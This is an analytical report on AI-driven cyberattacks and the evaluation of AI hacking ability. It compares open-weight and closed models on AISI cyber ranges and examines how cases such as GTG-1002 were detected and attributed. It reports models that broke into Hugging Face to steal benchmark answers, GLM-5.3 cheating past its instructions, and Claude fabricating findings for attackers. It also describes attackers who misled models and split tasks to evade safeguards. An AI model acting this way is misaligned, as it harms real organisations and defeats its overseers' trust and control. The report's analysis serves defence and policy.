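Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was a much harder target. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the ExploitGym benchmark on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with the models' refusals reduced. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions. According to OpenAI (2026), they broke in by combining stolen credentials with zero-day vulnerabilities and took the solutions from a production database. They also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

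Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's side. After getting in, the agents gained higher permissions, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of connected servers) over a weekend. They accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

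The intrusion fills several gaps in the test evidence. The models began outside Hugging Face's network, had to find their own way in, and faced a company with a security team. OpenAI adds that the models didn't have the source code of the systems they attacked, and concludes that the abilities seen in AISI's tests "do apply in real-world settings".

That conclusion is sound for this target, and the victim's account supports it as well as the developer's. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers, and the two accounts agree on the main events. But a single success doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed. OpenAI has not said which model did which part, and the more capable one was never meant for release. The models also used a great deal of computation just to get out of the test environment.

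The defenders caught the agents, but only after the agents had reached the data. Hugging Face's AI system for sorting security alerts flagged the intrusion, and staff then stopped it. The agents had left more than 17,000 recorded events. If each event had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of alerting a defender, an attack of that length would go unnoticed only about 18% of the time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the response that weekend was slower.

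Hugging Face described the attack as driven "end to end" by an autonomous system. Five months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* had stated that nobody had reported such a case. No criminal had chosen the target, and the people running the test had not asked for an attack on it.

Safeguards also hindered the investigation. When Hugging Face asked commercial frontier models to analyse the attack records, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

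## How soon do openly available models catch up?

Hugging Face could analyse the attack with GLM-5.2 because no provider was filtering its staff's requests. Zhipu AI, the Chinese company that developed the model, had published its weights, the files needed to run it. Criminals can download the same files. Most of the best-performing models in the tests described so far are closed, meaning people can use them only through a service the developer controls. That control protects the public only until an open-weight model can do the same things.

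### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban accounts, improve the filters or withdraw the model. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people with the weights can often undo this training easily.

Investigators also lose a source of evidence, because an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no prompts on a developer's servers. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, urges the UK to clarify, before criminal use of these models becomes routine, how its investigatory powers apply.

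AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. While it lasts, defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

### Matching open models with older closed ones

AISI estimates the lag by finding the earlier closed model that performs most like an open one and counting the months between their releases. It published its first such comparison in July 2026, covering GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

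AISI gave the models 70 of its narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen need a technical background but little security knowledge, while the eight hardest are meant for people with at least ten years' experience in the field. AISI also ran both models on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

| Open model | Closest match on narrow tasks | Closest match on The Last Ones |
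|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

From these results, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, the best open model it had tested, was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models of January to September 2025. V4-Pro was further behind on The Last Ones, where it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

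The narrow tasks are stronger evidence than the ranges, which are fewer and give results that are harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty, and the closest matches stayed the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task. On The Last Ones, one of the ranges, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a plan for that long.

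Lyptus Research's estimate falls in the same range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that an open model trailed the best closed models by 5.7 months, and *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, identifies the open model as GLM-5. This lag equals Lyptus's recent doubling time for time horizons, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models.

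The same conversion works for any lag:

closed model's horizon ÷ open model's horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open models can. At the older lag of 6 to 10 months, the ratio would be 2.4 to 4.4. If the doubling time was the same in both periods, the gap in ability narrowed too.

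### After a jump at the frontier

The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat those two models' jump as quickly. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, was an early test. AISI examined it with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

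The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 well behind the newest closed models. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, the test built on known flaws in a browser engine, K3 scored 32%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 failed to use any of the 41 flaws to run its own code, while the most capable models succeeded with 20 of them on average.

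These results give several lags. K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which Mythos Preview had first done about three months earlier. K3's average of 17 steps was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months old. K3 had not yet matched any model that could run code on ExploitBench, so the lag for that ability could not be calculated. After a jump in capability, the abilities that open models pick up first produce short lags, while those they still lack produce no figure. Early estimates can therefore make open models look closer to catching up than they are, depending on which ability is tested.

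Open models are closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking, and Epoch AI puts their average lag in general ability at three months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, as a possible explanation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would see few examples of advanced hacking. This hypothesis assumes that K3 learned partly from Claude.

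Even if filters slowed open models down, the delay in exploit writing was short. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in drawing attention to Zhipu's weak safeguards. CAISI separately found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, although that is a weaker claim than that it equals Mythos Preview.

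Irregular's tests are another reason to be cautious about GLM-5.3's scores. The model completed multistage attacks, but in separate evaluations it broke its instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it reached some correct answers that way.

### Three ranges with stronger defences

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later part of its training. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with a closed model from June on three new cyber ranges.

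The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) lists its defences as antivirus software on every machine, signed network traffic and a ban on weaker login methods. The agent starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, the agent starts outside the network with no login credentials, and its only target at first is a website that AISI deliberately left vulnerable. The machines also have current security updates, and the accounts have fewer permissions. The third range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted attack route.

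| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 completed, average step 20 | 2 of 10 completed, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 completed | None of 10 completed, best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | None of 12 completed | None of 12 completed |

AISI had to disable Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison. It tested Kimi as Moonshot had released it, and Kimi refused nothing.

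Mythos 5 and Kimi could have "comparable" results and still differ considerably in capability. If Mythos 5's true completion rate on Doing Life were 40% and Kimi's only 20%, Kimi would still match or beat it about 22% of the time when each made ten attempts. The models' similar average number of steps completed makes a gap that large less likely, but AISI says it cannot rule out modest differences.

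The two models tied on Zero Energy only because both failed. Twelve failures in a row imply, with 95% confidence, that a model's true success rate is below about 22%, whereas AISI had found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every completed run. The frontier had already advanced by the time an open model reached its June level.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out. It published the weights, and so lost control of the model, at about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held". If it continues to hold, an open model should match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, between January and April 2027. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.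 Both forecasts assume that open developers can match the latest jump in capability as they did the previous one.

They also assume that developers will choose to publish what they have. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training because it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On the company's own test of exploiting real flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks and a version without the cuts solved 90.5%. But the original K3 scored only 33.3%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), so the cuts lowered the score by less than ten points while the new training as a whole raised it by almost 48. Moonshot had kept the general coding skills, which probably account for much of the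 gain.

Governments could also slow publication. In October, China proposed export controls on AI tools for finding software flaws, though the measures are still a draft.

### From a matched score to a matched threat

Two models that match in AISI's tests may not be equally dangerous in practice. None of the three ranges had defenders who responded to the attack, and the December comparison did not test exploit writing. A model could match Mythos 5 on these networks and still be worse at breaking into other networks.

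A matched score understates the threat from the open model in one respect, because AISI tested Mythos 5 without its safeguards and few attackers can use it that way. For a criminal who cannot get round a closed model's restrictions, an open model five months behind the frontier may be the most capable one available. Attackers can also adapt an open model to their own purposes. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models in its July tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

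Price is not much of an obstacle. In July AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, not counting failed attempts. If each failure cost the same, a success on Doing Life would cost about $140 in total, and one on Doing Life Advanced about $420.

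However, these prices are for models hosted by someone else, who may keep records or cut off a customer. An attacker who wants complete privacy needs the hardware to run the model. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte each, they would fill about 3,000 gigabytes of memory, almost 200 times what a laptop with 16 gigabytes has. A well-funded group could afford suitable machines, unlike a teenager at home. Smaller open models are easier to run privately but usually less capable.

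There is little public evidence so far that the strongest open models have caused serious harm. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed in early October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. Lambert uses this to argue against banning open models. This is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time to discover and investigate an intrusion, and attacks with a privately run model are the hardest to attribute. Attackers also don't need a frontier model. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that open models were already "extremely useful" for various kinds of offensive work, citing as an example an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an older model than K3.

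### What defenders gain

Open weights let organisations that cannot send their data elsewhere run a model themselves. The kitchen company could have a model search its production-planning program for security flaws without showing the code to an AI developer. It could also adapt the model to that program and keep using the same version for years. Moonshot argues that this access helps more organisations secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. Fasano and colleagues criticise GLM-5.3 but agree that defenders can benefit from its abilities.

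Nobody can take a downloaded model away from the defenders who use it. Martin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. A defender in another country who relied on Mythos would have had to find a replacement, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working.

Finding flaws sooner helps only if someone fixes them. About two months after GLM-5.3 became public, maintainers had patched only a small share of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

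## How is malicious use of AI detected and verified?

If a criminal group published the kitchen company's stolen designs, the company could probably establish that somebody had broken in and roughly when. It would be harder to establish whether an AI agent had done the work, because the victim and the AI developer each see only part of an attack. A person reading the developer's logs could also mistake a real attack for a simulation, as Claude models did when they attacked real companies in the tests that went wrong in 2026.

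### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | What investigators see directly | What they have to infer | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI developer's account logs | Prompts, the model's replies, the actions it requested and the results it received | Whether the target was real, who was typing, and what happened outside the service | The developer and anyone it shares the logs with |
| Traces at the victim | Which accounts and machines the intruder used, and often what they took | Whether an AI chose the actions | The victim, the firm it hires, and others if they publish the traces |
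| Material from attackers' servers | Tools, stolen files and sometimes saved AI sessions | Whether the material is complete and genuine, and whose it was | Anyone with a copy |
| Government investigation | Records that officials obtain from all of these places | Often, who gave the orders | Courts and oversight bodies, and the public if officials publish the evidence |

The AI developer's account logs are the best evidence that an attacker used AI. If the AI acted as an agent rather than only giving advice, the logs also show how the target responded, because the software running the agent sends the result of each action back to the model. But the logs can contain victims' data and working attack code, so outsiders usually see only a summary.

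Investigators at the victim's end mostly have to infer AI use from how the intruder behaved. The security firm Volexity did this in October 2025 for a China-aligned group that it calls UTA0388. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the firm's warning that "no single data point can provide conclusive evidence" of large language model use. Volexity relied on a combination of signs, including the group's nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns. Each has another possible explanation, since careless people also make nonsensical decisions and a bigger team can work faster.

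Some malicious programs contain direct evidence that they use AI. In its 2025 report on AI misuse, Google described QUIETVAULT, which steals developers' login details and contains a prompt for AI tools already installed on the victim's computer. Anyone with a copy of the program can find the prompt. Google labels QUIETVAULT "observed in operations" and another program, PROMPTFLUX, "experimental", so readers can tell real use from attempts. However, a prompt inside a program shows only that AI was used for one narrow task, and the rest of the attack may have involved no AI.

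Attackers' own servers could provide the most detailed evidence. In the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude kept written records of the services it found, the logins it collected and the progress of each attack. Investigators who recovered such files would have a running account of the campaign, though it might repeat the model's false claims of success. Attackers also reveal their activities in public. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study of Russian-speaking malware developers, linked ChatGPT accounts to criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for those groups.

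Unlike a company, a government can demand records from the AI developer, the victim and the firm that rented out the servers, and compare them. It may also have intelligence that it never publishes. A public accusation by a government therefore carries weight, but outsiders often can't examine the evidence behind it unless the case reaches a court.

### Four claims in one headline

A headline such as "Chinese state hackers used AI to run an autonomous attack" contains four claims: that an attack happened, that the attackers used AI, that the AI did most of the work, and that a particular group was responsible. Strong evidence for one claim can be no evidence for another. For example, a developer's logs can prove that someone used its model without showing who it was.

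In the UTA0388 case, Volexity and OpenAI each had their own evidence that the attackers used AI, which makes the conclusion firmer. Volexity had phishing emails and malware, and OpenAI had the ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study on phishing, reports that in at least one case the email address used to register an account had also reportedly sent phishing messages. Code that the account holders worked on overlapped with the group's malware, GOVERSHELL. Volexity had found five variants of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*.

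OpenAI was more restrained on the other two claims. It found that the operators wanted "incremental efficiency" in work they already did, such as writing polite emails in several languages and repairing code, so people were still running the operation. It described the targets, which included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks, as consistent with Chinese intelligence requirements, but did not name an agency. The operators had researched ways to automate mass phishing with a model from DeepSeek, but OpenAI couldn't tell whether they had gone ahead.

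### The extortion case of August 2025

Three months before the spying campaign became public, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. The criminal, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002, potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude worked inside victims' networks and helped decide which data to take. It also analysed stolen financial records to set each ransom and wrote the ransom notes, which demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

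Anthropic's report on the case includes a session summary, an analysis of a hacked organisation and a ransom note, all labelled "simulated". The company understandably withheld the real ones, which would have exposed the victims, but readers can't use simulated documents to check its account. Anthropic gave technical indicators only to selected partners and did not report whether anyone had paid the ransom.

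### What Anthropic reported about GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it named GTG-1002, using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

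Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, explained the detection to Congress that December (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic caught the campaign within two weeks of the first hostile activity it could confirm. An automated system flagged the activity, and staff then investigated, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations over the next ten days. Asked why detection had taken two weeks, Graham said that the attackers had hidden where their traffic came from, misled the model about the purpose of the work, and split the work into parts that looked harmless separately. Staff had to connect those parts before they could see the attack.

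The attackers built a scaffold that took a target from a human operator and gave tasks to several copies of Claude. Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and started the system |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once | Gave general direction |
| 3. Finding weaknesses | Looked for flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in |
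| 4. Lateral movement | Collected logins and tested what each one opened | Reviewed the logins and approved access to sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Documentation | Recorded the whole operation | Apparently passed some of the access to other teams |

People kept control of the decisions that were hardest to reverse. Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps four to six of these per hacking campaign, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

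Later accounts described a larger attack than Anthropic had reported. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by reporting that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but 30 was the number targeted. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner called it an attack on US organisations. Anthropic's report places the targets in "multiple countries", and Graham's written statement mentions foreign governments and global companies.

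SC Media reads "a handful" as three to five successes, or 10 to 17% of the targets. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how a human team would have done against the same 30 organisations. It could reflect good defences or a weak attacker. A low rate also matters less to an attacker if each extra attempt takes little money or effort.

Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", for instance by reporting logins that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic gave no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how often Claude's findings were false.

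Because of these errors, a log entry in which Claude reports taking over a server doesn't prove that it did. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions but doesn't say how. The output of the attackers' tools and confirmation from the victims would help verify an intrusion.

### What does the 80–90% count?

Anthropic's most quoted finding is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but the company has described what it measured in several ways. The report applies the figure to "tactical operations" in one place and "all tactical work" in another, and gives the human share as 10 to 20% of "total effort". Graham told Congress that the attackers had automated 80 to 90% of the work that previously required humans, while his written statement applies the figure to the campaign's tasks. These measures can differ widely. If an agent completes nine trivial tasks and a person completes one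 very hard one, the agent has done 90% of the tasks but perhaps a tenth of the work.

Anthropic derived the figure from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. It did not publish a calculation, but its other numbers allow a rough comparison. In its example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In its example of extracting a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the working time in both examples would be between 86 and 99%, mostly above the published range. Its share would be even higher if measured by requests, since activity peaked at thousands of requests and people made only a few decisions per campaign.

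A comparison with human labour gives a share closer to the 80 to 90% estimate. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator, which would make its share ten elevenths, or 91%. This doesn't confirm the 80 to 90%, because both estimates come from the same company and the same logs.

Whichever measure Anthropic used, it seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built the scaffold and that this was the hardest part. Suppose, for illustration, that people spent 500 hours building the scaffold and that the campaign then took 1,000 hours of work, of which Claude did 850. Claude's share of the total would be 57% instead of 85%. If the group used the same scaffold for five such campaigns, the share would rise to 77%. Preparation therefore matters much more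 for judging what a newcomer could do than for judging how fast an established group can repeat its attacks.

The figure also doesn't separate Claude's work from that of ordinary software. Rates of several operations per second rule out a person typing each command, but conventional scanning programs have worked at that speed for decades, and the attackers used many such programs. The rates therefore don't prove the use of an autonomous model, although Anthropic argues that they do. The scaffold itself kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. Better evidence of Claude's own contribution is that it read far more data than it wrote, which fits Anthropic's account that it was analysing stolen files rather than answering questions.

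The small human share seems at odds with the false findings, because a few minutes per stage is little time for people to validate every result carefully. Perhaps they checked only the results they meant to use, or let Claude test its own claims by trying the logins. Klein said the campaign still needed a human operator, which was why the company had not called it "fully automatic" or "fully agentic". Under the three degrees of involvement described earlier, Claude was an operator within each phase, and people decided whether to start the next one.

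### The critics and the missing indicators

Many security researchers objected within days. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), some called the report "made up" and others thought it overstated a real incident.

Most of the complaints were that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a server's address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Other organisations can search their own records for these traces to find out whether the same attackers have targeted them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report therefore gave readers nothing they could act on, and that existing tools already detected the techniques it described. A specialist who writes as djnn made a similar point and listed what such reports normally contain, from the attackers' tools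 to the type of data they stole. The report included almost none of this, so outsiders could verify very little.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has sharing agreements, but didn't want to release them publicly. So people outside Anthropic could check some of the evidence, but the public doesn't know who they are or what they concluded. A firm without such an agreement, like the kitchen company, couldn't search its own records for the indicators.

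Indicators such as server addresses can help to establish that an attack took place and perhaps connect it with a known group, but they would not have settled the argument about autonomy because they don't show whether a person or the AI chose each command. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had intervened or where the model had failed. She asked for prompts, code samples and examples of failures. Publishing a few real sessions with the victims' details removed would have answered more of the criticism than publishing more addresses, though it might also have taught other attackers.

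Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted the story. He told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can", when legitimate users had to put up with refusals and nonsense. As a claim about what AI can do, this objection is much weaker now, because models have since completed whole simulated networks on their own. It was stronger in autumn 2025, when the best models got only part of the way through AISI's simulated company network. However, those models had no person to check their work and approve each phase, whereas GTG-1002 did.

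Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models "out of existence". Anthropic does have a conflict of interest, though LeCun wasn't neutral either, since Meta published open models. Anthropic's report ends by recommending AI for cyber defence, which the company sells. In his testimony, Graham used the case to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

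On the other hand, Anthropic admits in the report that a customer used its product to break into companies and governments, and that its safeguards took up to two weeks to catch it. If Anthropic had invented the story to advertise itself, it would probably have chosen a more flattering one. Its commercial interest is a better reason to doubt adjectives such as "unprecedented" and the generous-sounding percentage than to doubt that the attack happened.

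### Was it the Chinese state?

Anthropic said in November 2025 that it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but didn't give its reasons. Klein later gave some of them to CyberScoop, saying that the servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers and that the targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. The operators worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that the operators also took lunch breaks. Klein said there was further evidence he couldn't disclose.

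Overlapping servers are the strongest of these reasons, provided that other groups don't rent the same ones, but outsiders can't check the overlap. The working hours are weaker evidence, because several other countries share China's time zone and a group that wanted to look Chinese could keep Chinese office hours. The holiday narrows the list of possible countries slightly.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of tool strange. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group that wanted secrecy could use a private model, and that it would know a large American company might be watching. She suggested that the group may have wanted Washington to notice. Graham gave a simpler explanation, that American models were the best available. OpenAI's cases support him to some extent, since operators with apparent links to China had also used ChatGPT for ordinary phishing work that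 was clearly not meant as a message to Washington.

Anthropic has since used softer language in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which calls the November case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". That may only be shorthand in a report about other matters, but it reasonably describes what the public evidence supports.

### Has anyone confirmed the case since?

Several official-looking sources now describe the case, but all of them rely on Anthropic's account. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* attributes the attack to a group with a "likely China nexus" and lists about two dozen techniques. Its footnotes cite Anthropic's account for each technique, so the entry adds no new evidence. When the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited Anthropic to testify, it attributed its summary of the attack to "Anthropic's November 2025 report".

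Graham gave new details at the hearing under oath, which made lying riskier. But he works for Anthropic, and the other three witnesses came from Google, a quantum-security company and an investment firm. One of them cited Anthropic's report as proof of how attacks were changing. None presented evidence from a victim. SC Media had noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution, and the hearing provided no such confirmation.

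Later incidents make the account more plausible. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the same way of working had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated, including cases with some outside support. These incidents show that such a campaign is possible, but they can't establish how much of this one Claude carried out.

### What the developers publish

Public reporting of malicious AI use is recent. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly disclosed that they had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using AI services (Paganini, 2024, *Nation-state actors are using AI services and LLMs for cyberattacks*). The hackers used the services for tasks such as researching targets and preparing deceptive messages. The companies combined OpenAI's view of the accounts with Microsoft's experience of tracking the groups.

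OpenAI has published most regularly on malicious use. By October 2025, it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including scams and political influence campaigns as well as hacking groups, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover scams, influence campaigns and similar operations, but no network intrusions. OpenAI published its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) four months later. It often checks its findings against other people's. For example, it compared one set of Korean-language accounts with a report by the security firm Trellix on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions (OpenAI, October 2025).

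Google can combine Gemini's logs with evidence from its analysts, who study malware from real attacks. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, told the December hearing that state-backed groups had until recently used AI mainly for research, troubleshooting and writing, but that Google had now found malware that calls AI models during active operations. Google's 2026 report organizes the evidence by phase of attack, from finding flaws to running commands. Google says it disables the Gemini accounts of people who misuse them. Readers who have the malware can check some of Google's findings, but not those based on Gemini's logs.

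Microsoft's evidence comes more from the victims' side. In July 2026 it described a method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Two months later, Anthropic tied that method to a suspected Russian group that had used Claude. Microsoft's report supports the claim that the attacks happened, but the claim that the group used AI rests on Anthropic's logs.

Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026, as well as other work such as its study of 832 banned accounts. The September report has sections for indicators of compromise in several cases, which addresses one of the main complaints about the GTG-1002 report, but it still contains few original session records.

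All these companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic warns that its September examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. A rise in published cases may therefore mean only that a company chose to write about more of them.

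## At which stages of an attack do malicious users rely on AI?

Finding out what attackers usually ask AI to do requires data on many users, not just a few notable cases. Anthropic's June 2026 study, by Guru and colleagues, covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used Claude to write malware, and about one in fifteen had used it for lateral movement inside a victim's network.

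### From a banned account to a list of techniques

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned more accounts over the year, but Guru and colleagues kept only the 832 that had left enough detail to classify. They summarised what each account had done, picked out the techniques in the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations. They give no error rate for the matching.

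Together, the accounts covered all 14 tactics that ATT&CK listed at the time, though a tactic counts even if only one account used it. They also covered 482 different entries below the tactics. Guru and colleagues call these "sub-techniques" in one place and "techniques" in another, and probably counted both together. The next version of ATT&CK, which MITRE released in April 2026, had 522 sub-techniques for company networks and mobile phones combined. 482 would be more than nine in ten of these, and attackers are unlikely to have used that many, especially as the study found little sign of several common families of technique, such as attacks on cloud infrastructure.

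| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Privilege escalation and impact | 22.5% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

The study counts writing code for a technique as well as carrying the technique out. This explains why the third row seems to contradict the last two, given that attackers collect data after they have broken in. If a member of the group that attacked the kitchen company asks Claude for a program that searches a computer for contracts, this counts as data collection, a late stage in ATT&CK, even if the group hasn't broken into anything yet. The table therefore shows what the AI's work was for, which may differ from the stage the attack had reached. Some of the 54 accounts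 in the last row may also have been used only to write a tool for lateral movement.

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use AI less once they are inside a network. Lateral movement, privilege escalation, exfiltration (copying data out of the network) and impact together make up only 8.7% of the observations. Lateral movement alone accounts for 0.7%, or roughly 100 observations. The 8.7% total leaves out data collection, so it does not cover all AI use in the later stages.

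### What changed during the year

In the second half of the year, account discovery occurred 8.9% more often and automated exfiltration 6.2% more often. Phishing fell by 8.6%, and the development of malware and other tools by 12%. In its summary of the study, Anthropic describes this as a shift from getting into networks to working inside them. In the full version, Guru and colleagues more cautiously call it "a subtle directional shift" and add that the most common techniques changed little.

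These figures appear to be relative changes, not percentage points, because Guru and colleagues apply them to the number of "occurrences" and use "percentage points" only for the risk ratings. If 30% of accounts had used AI for account discovery in the first half, a relative rise of 8.9% would bring the share to about 33%, while a rise of 8.9 percentage points would bring it to about 39%.

Even the direction of the change is uncertain without the number of accounts in each half. If the 8.9% refers to a raw count and the second half had 10% more accounts, the average account would have used AI for account discovery slightly less than in the first half.

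The risk ratings changed much more. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose by 22.6 percentage points, from 33.5% in the first half to 56.1% in the second. If each half contained about 416 accounts, a difference this large would almost never occur by chance. The meaning of this rise depends on how Anthropic calculates the score.

### How the risk score works

Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score runs from 0 to 100 and adds up three parts.

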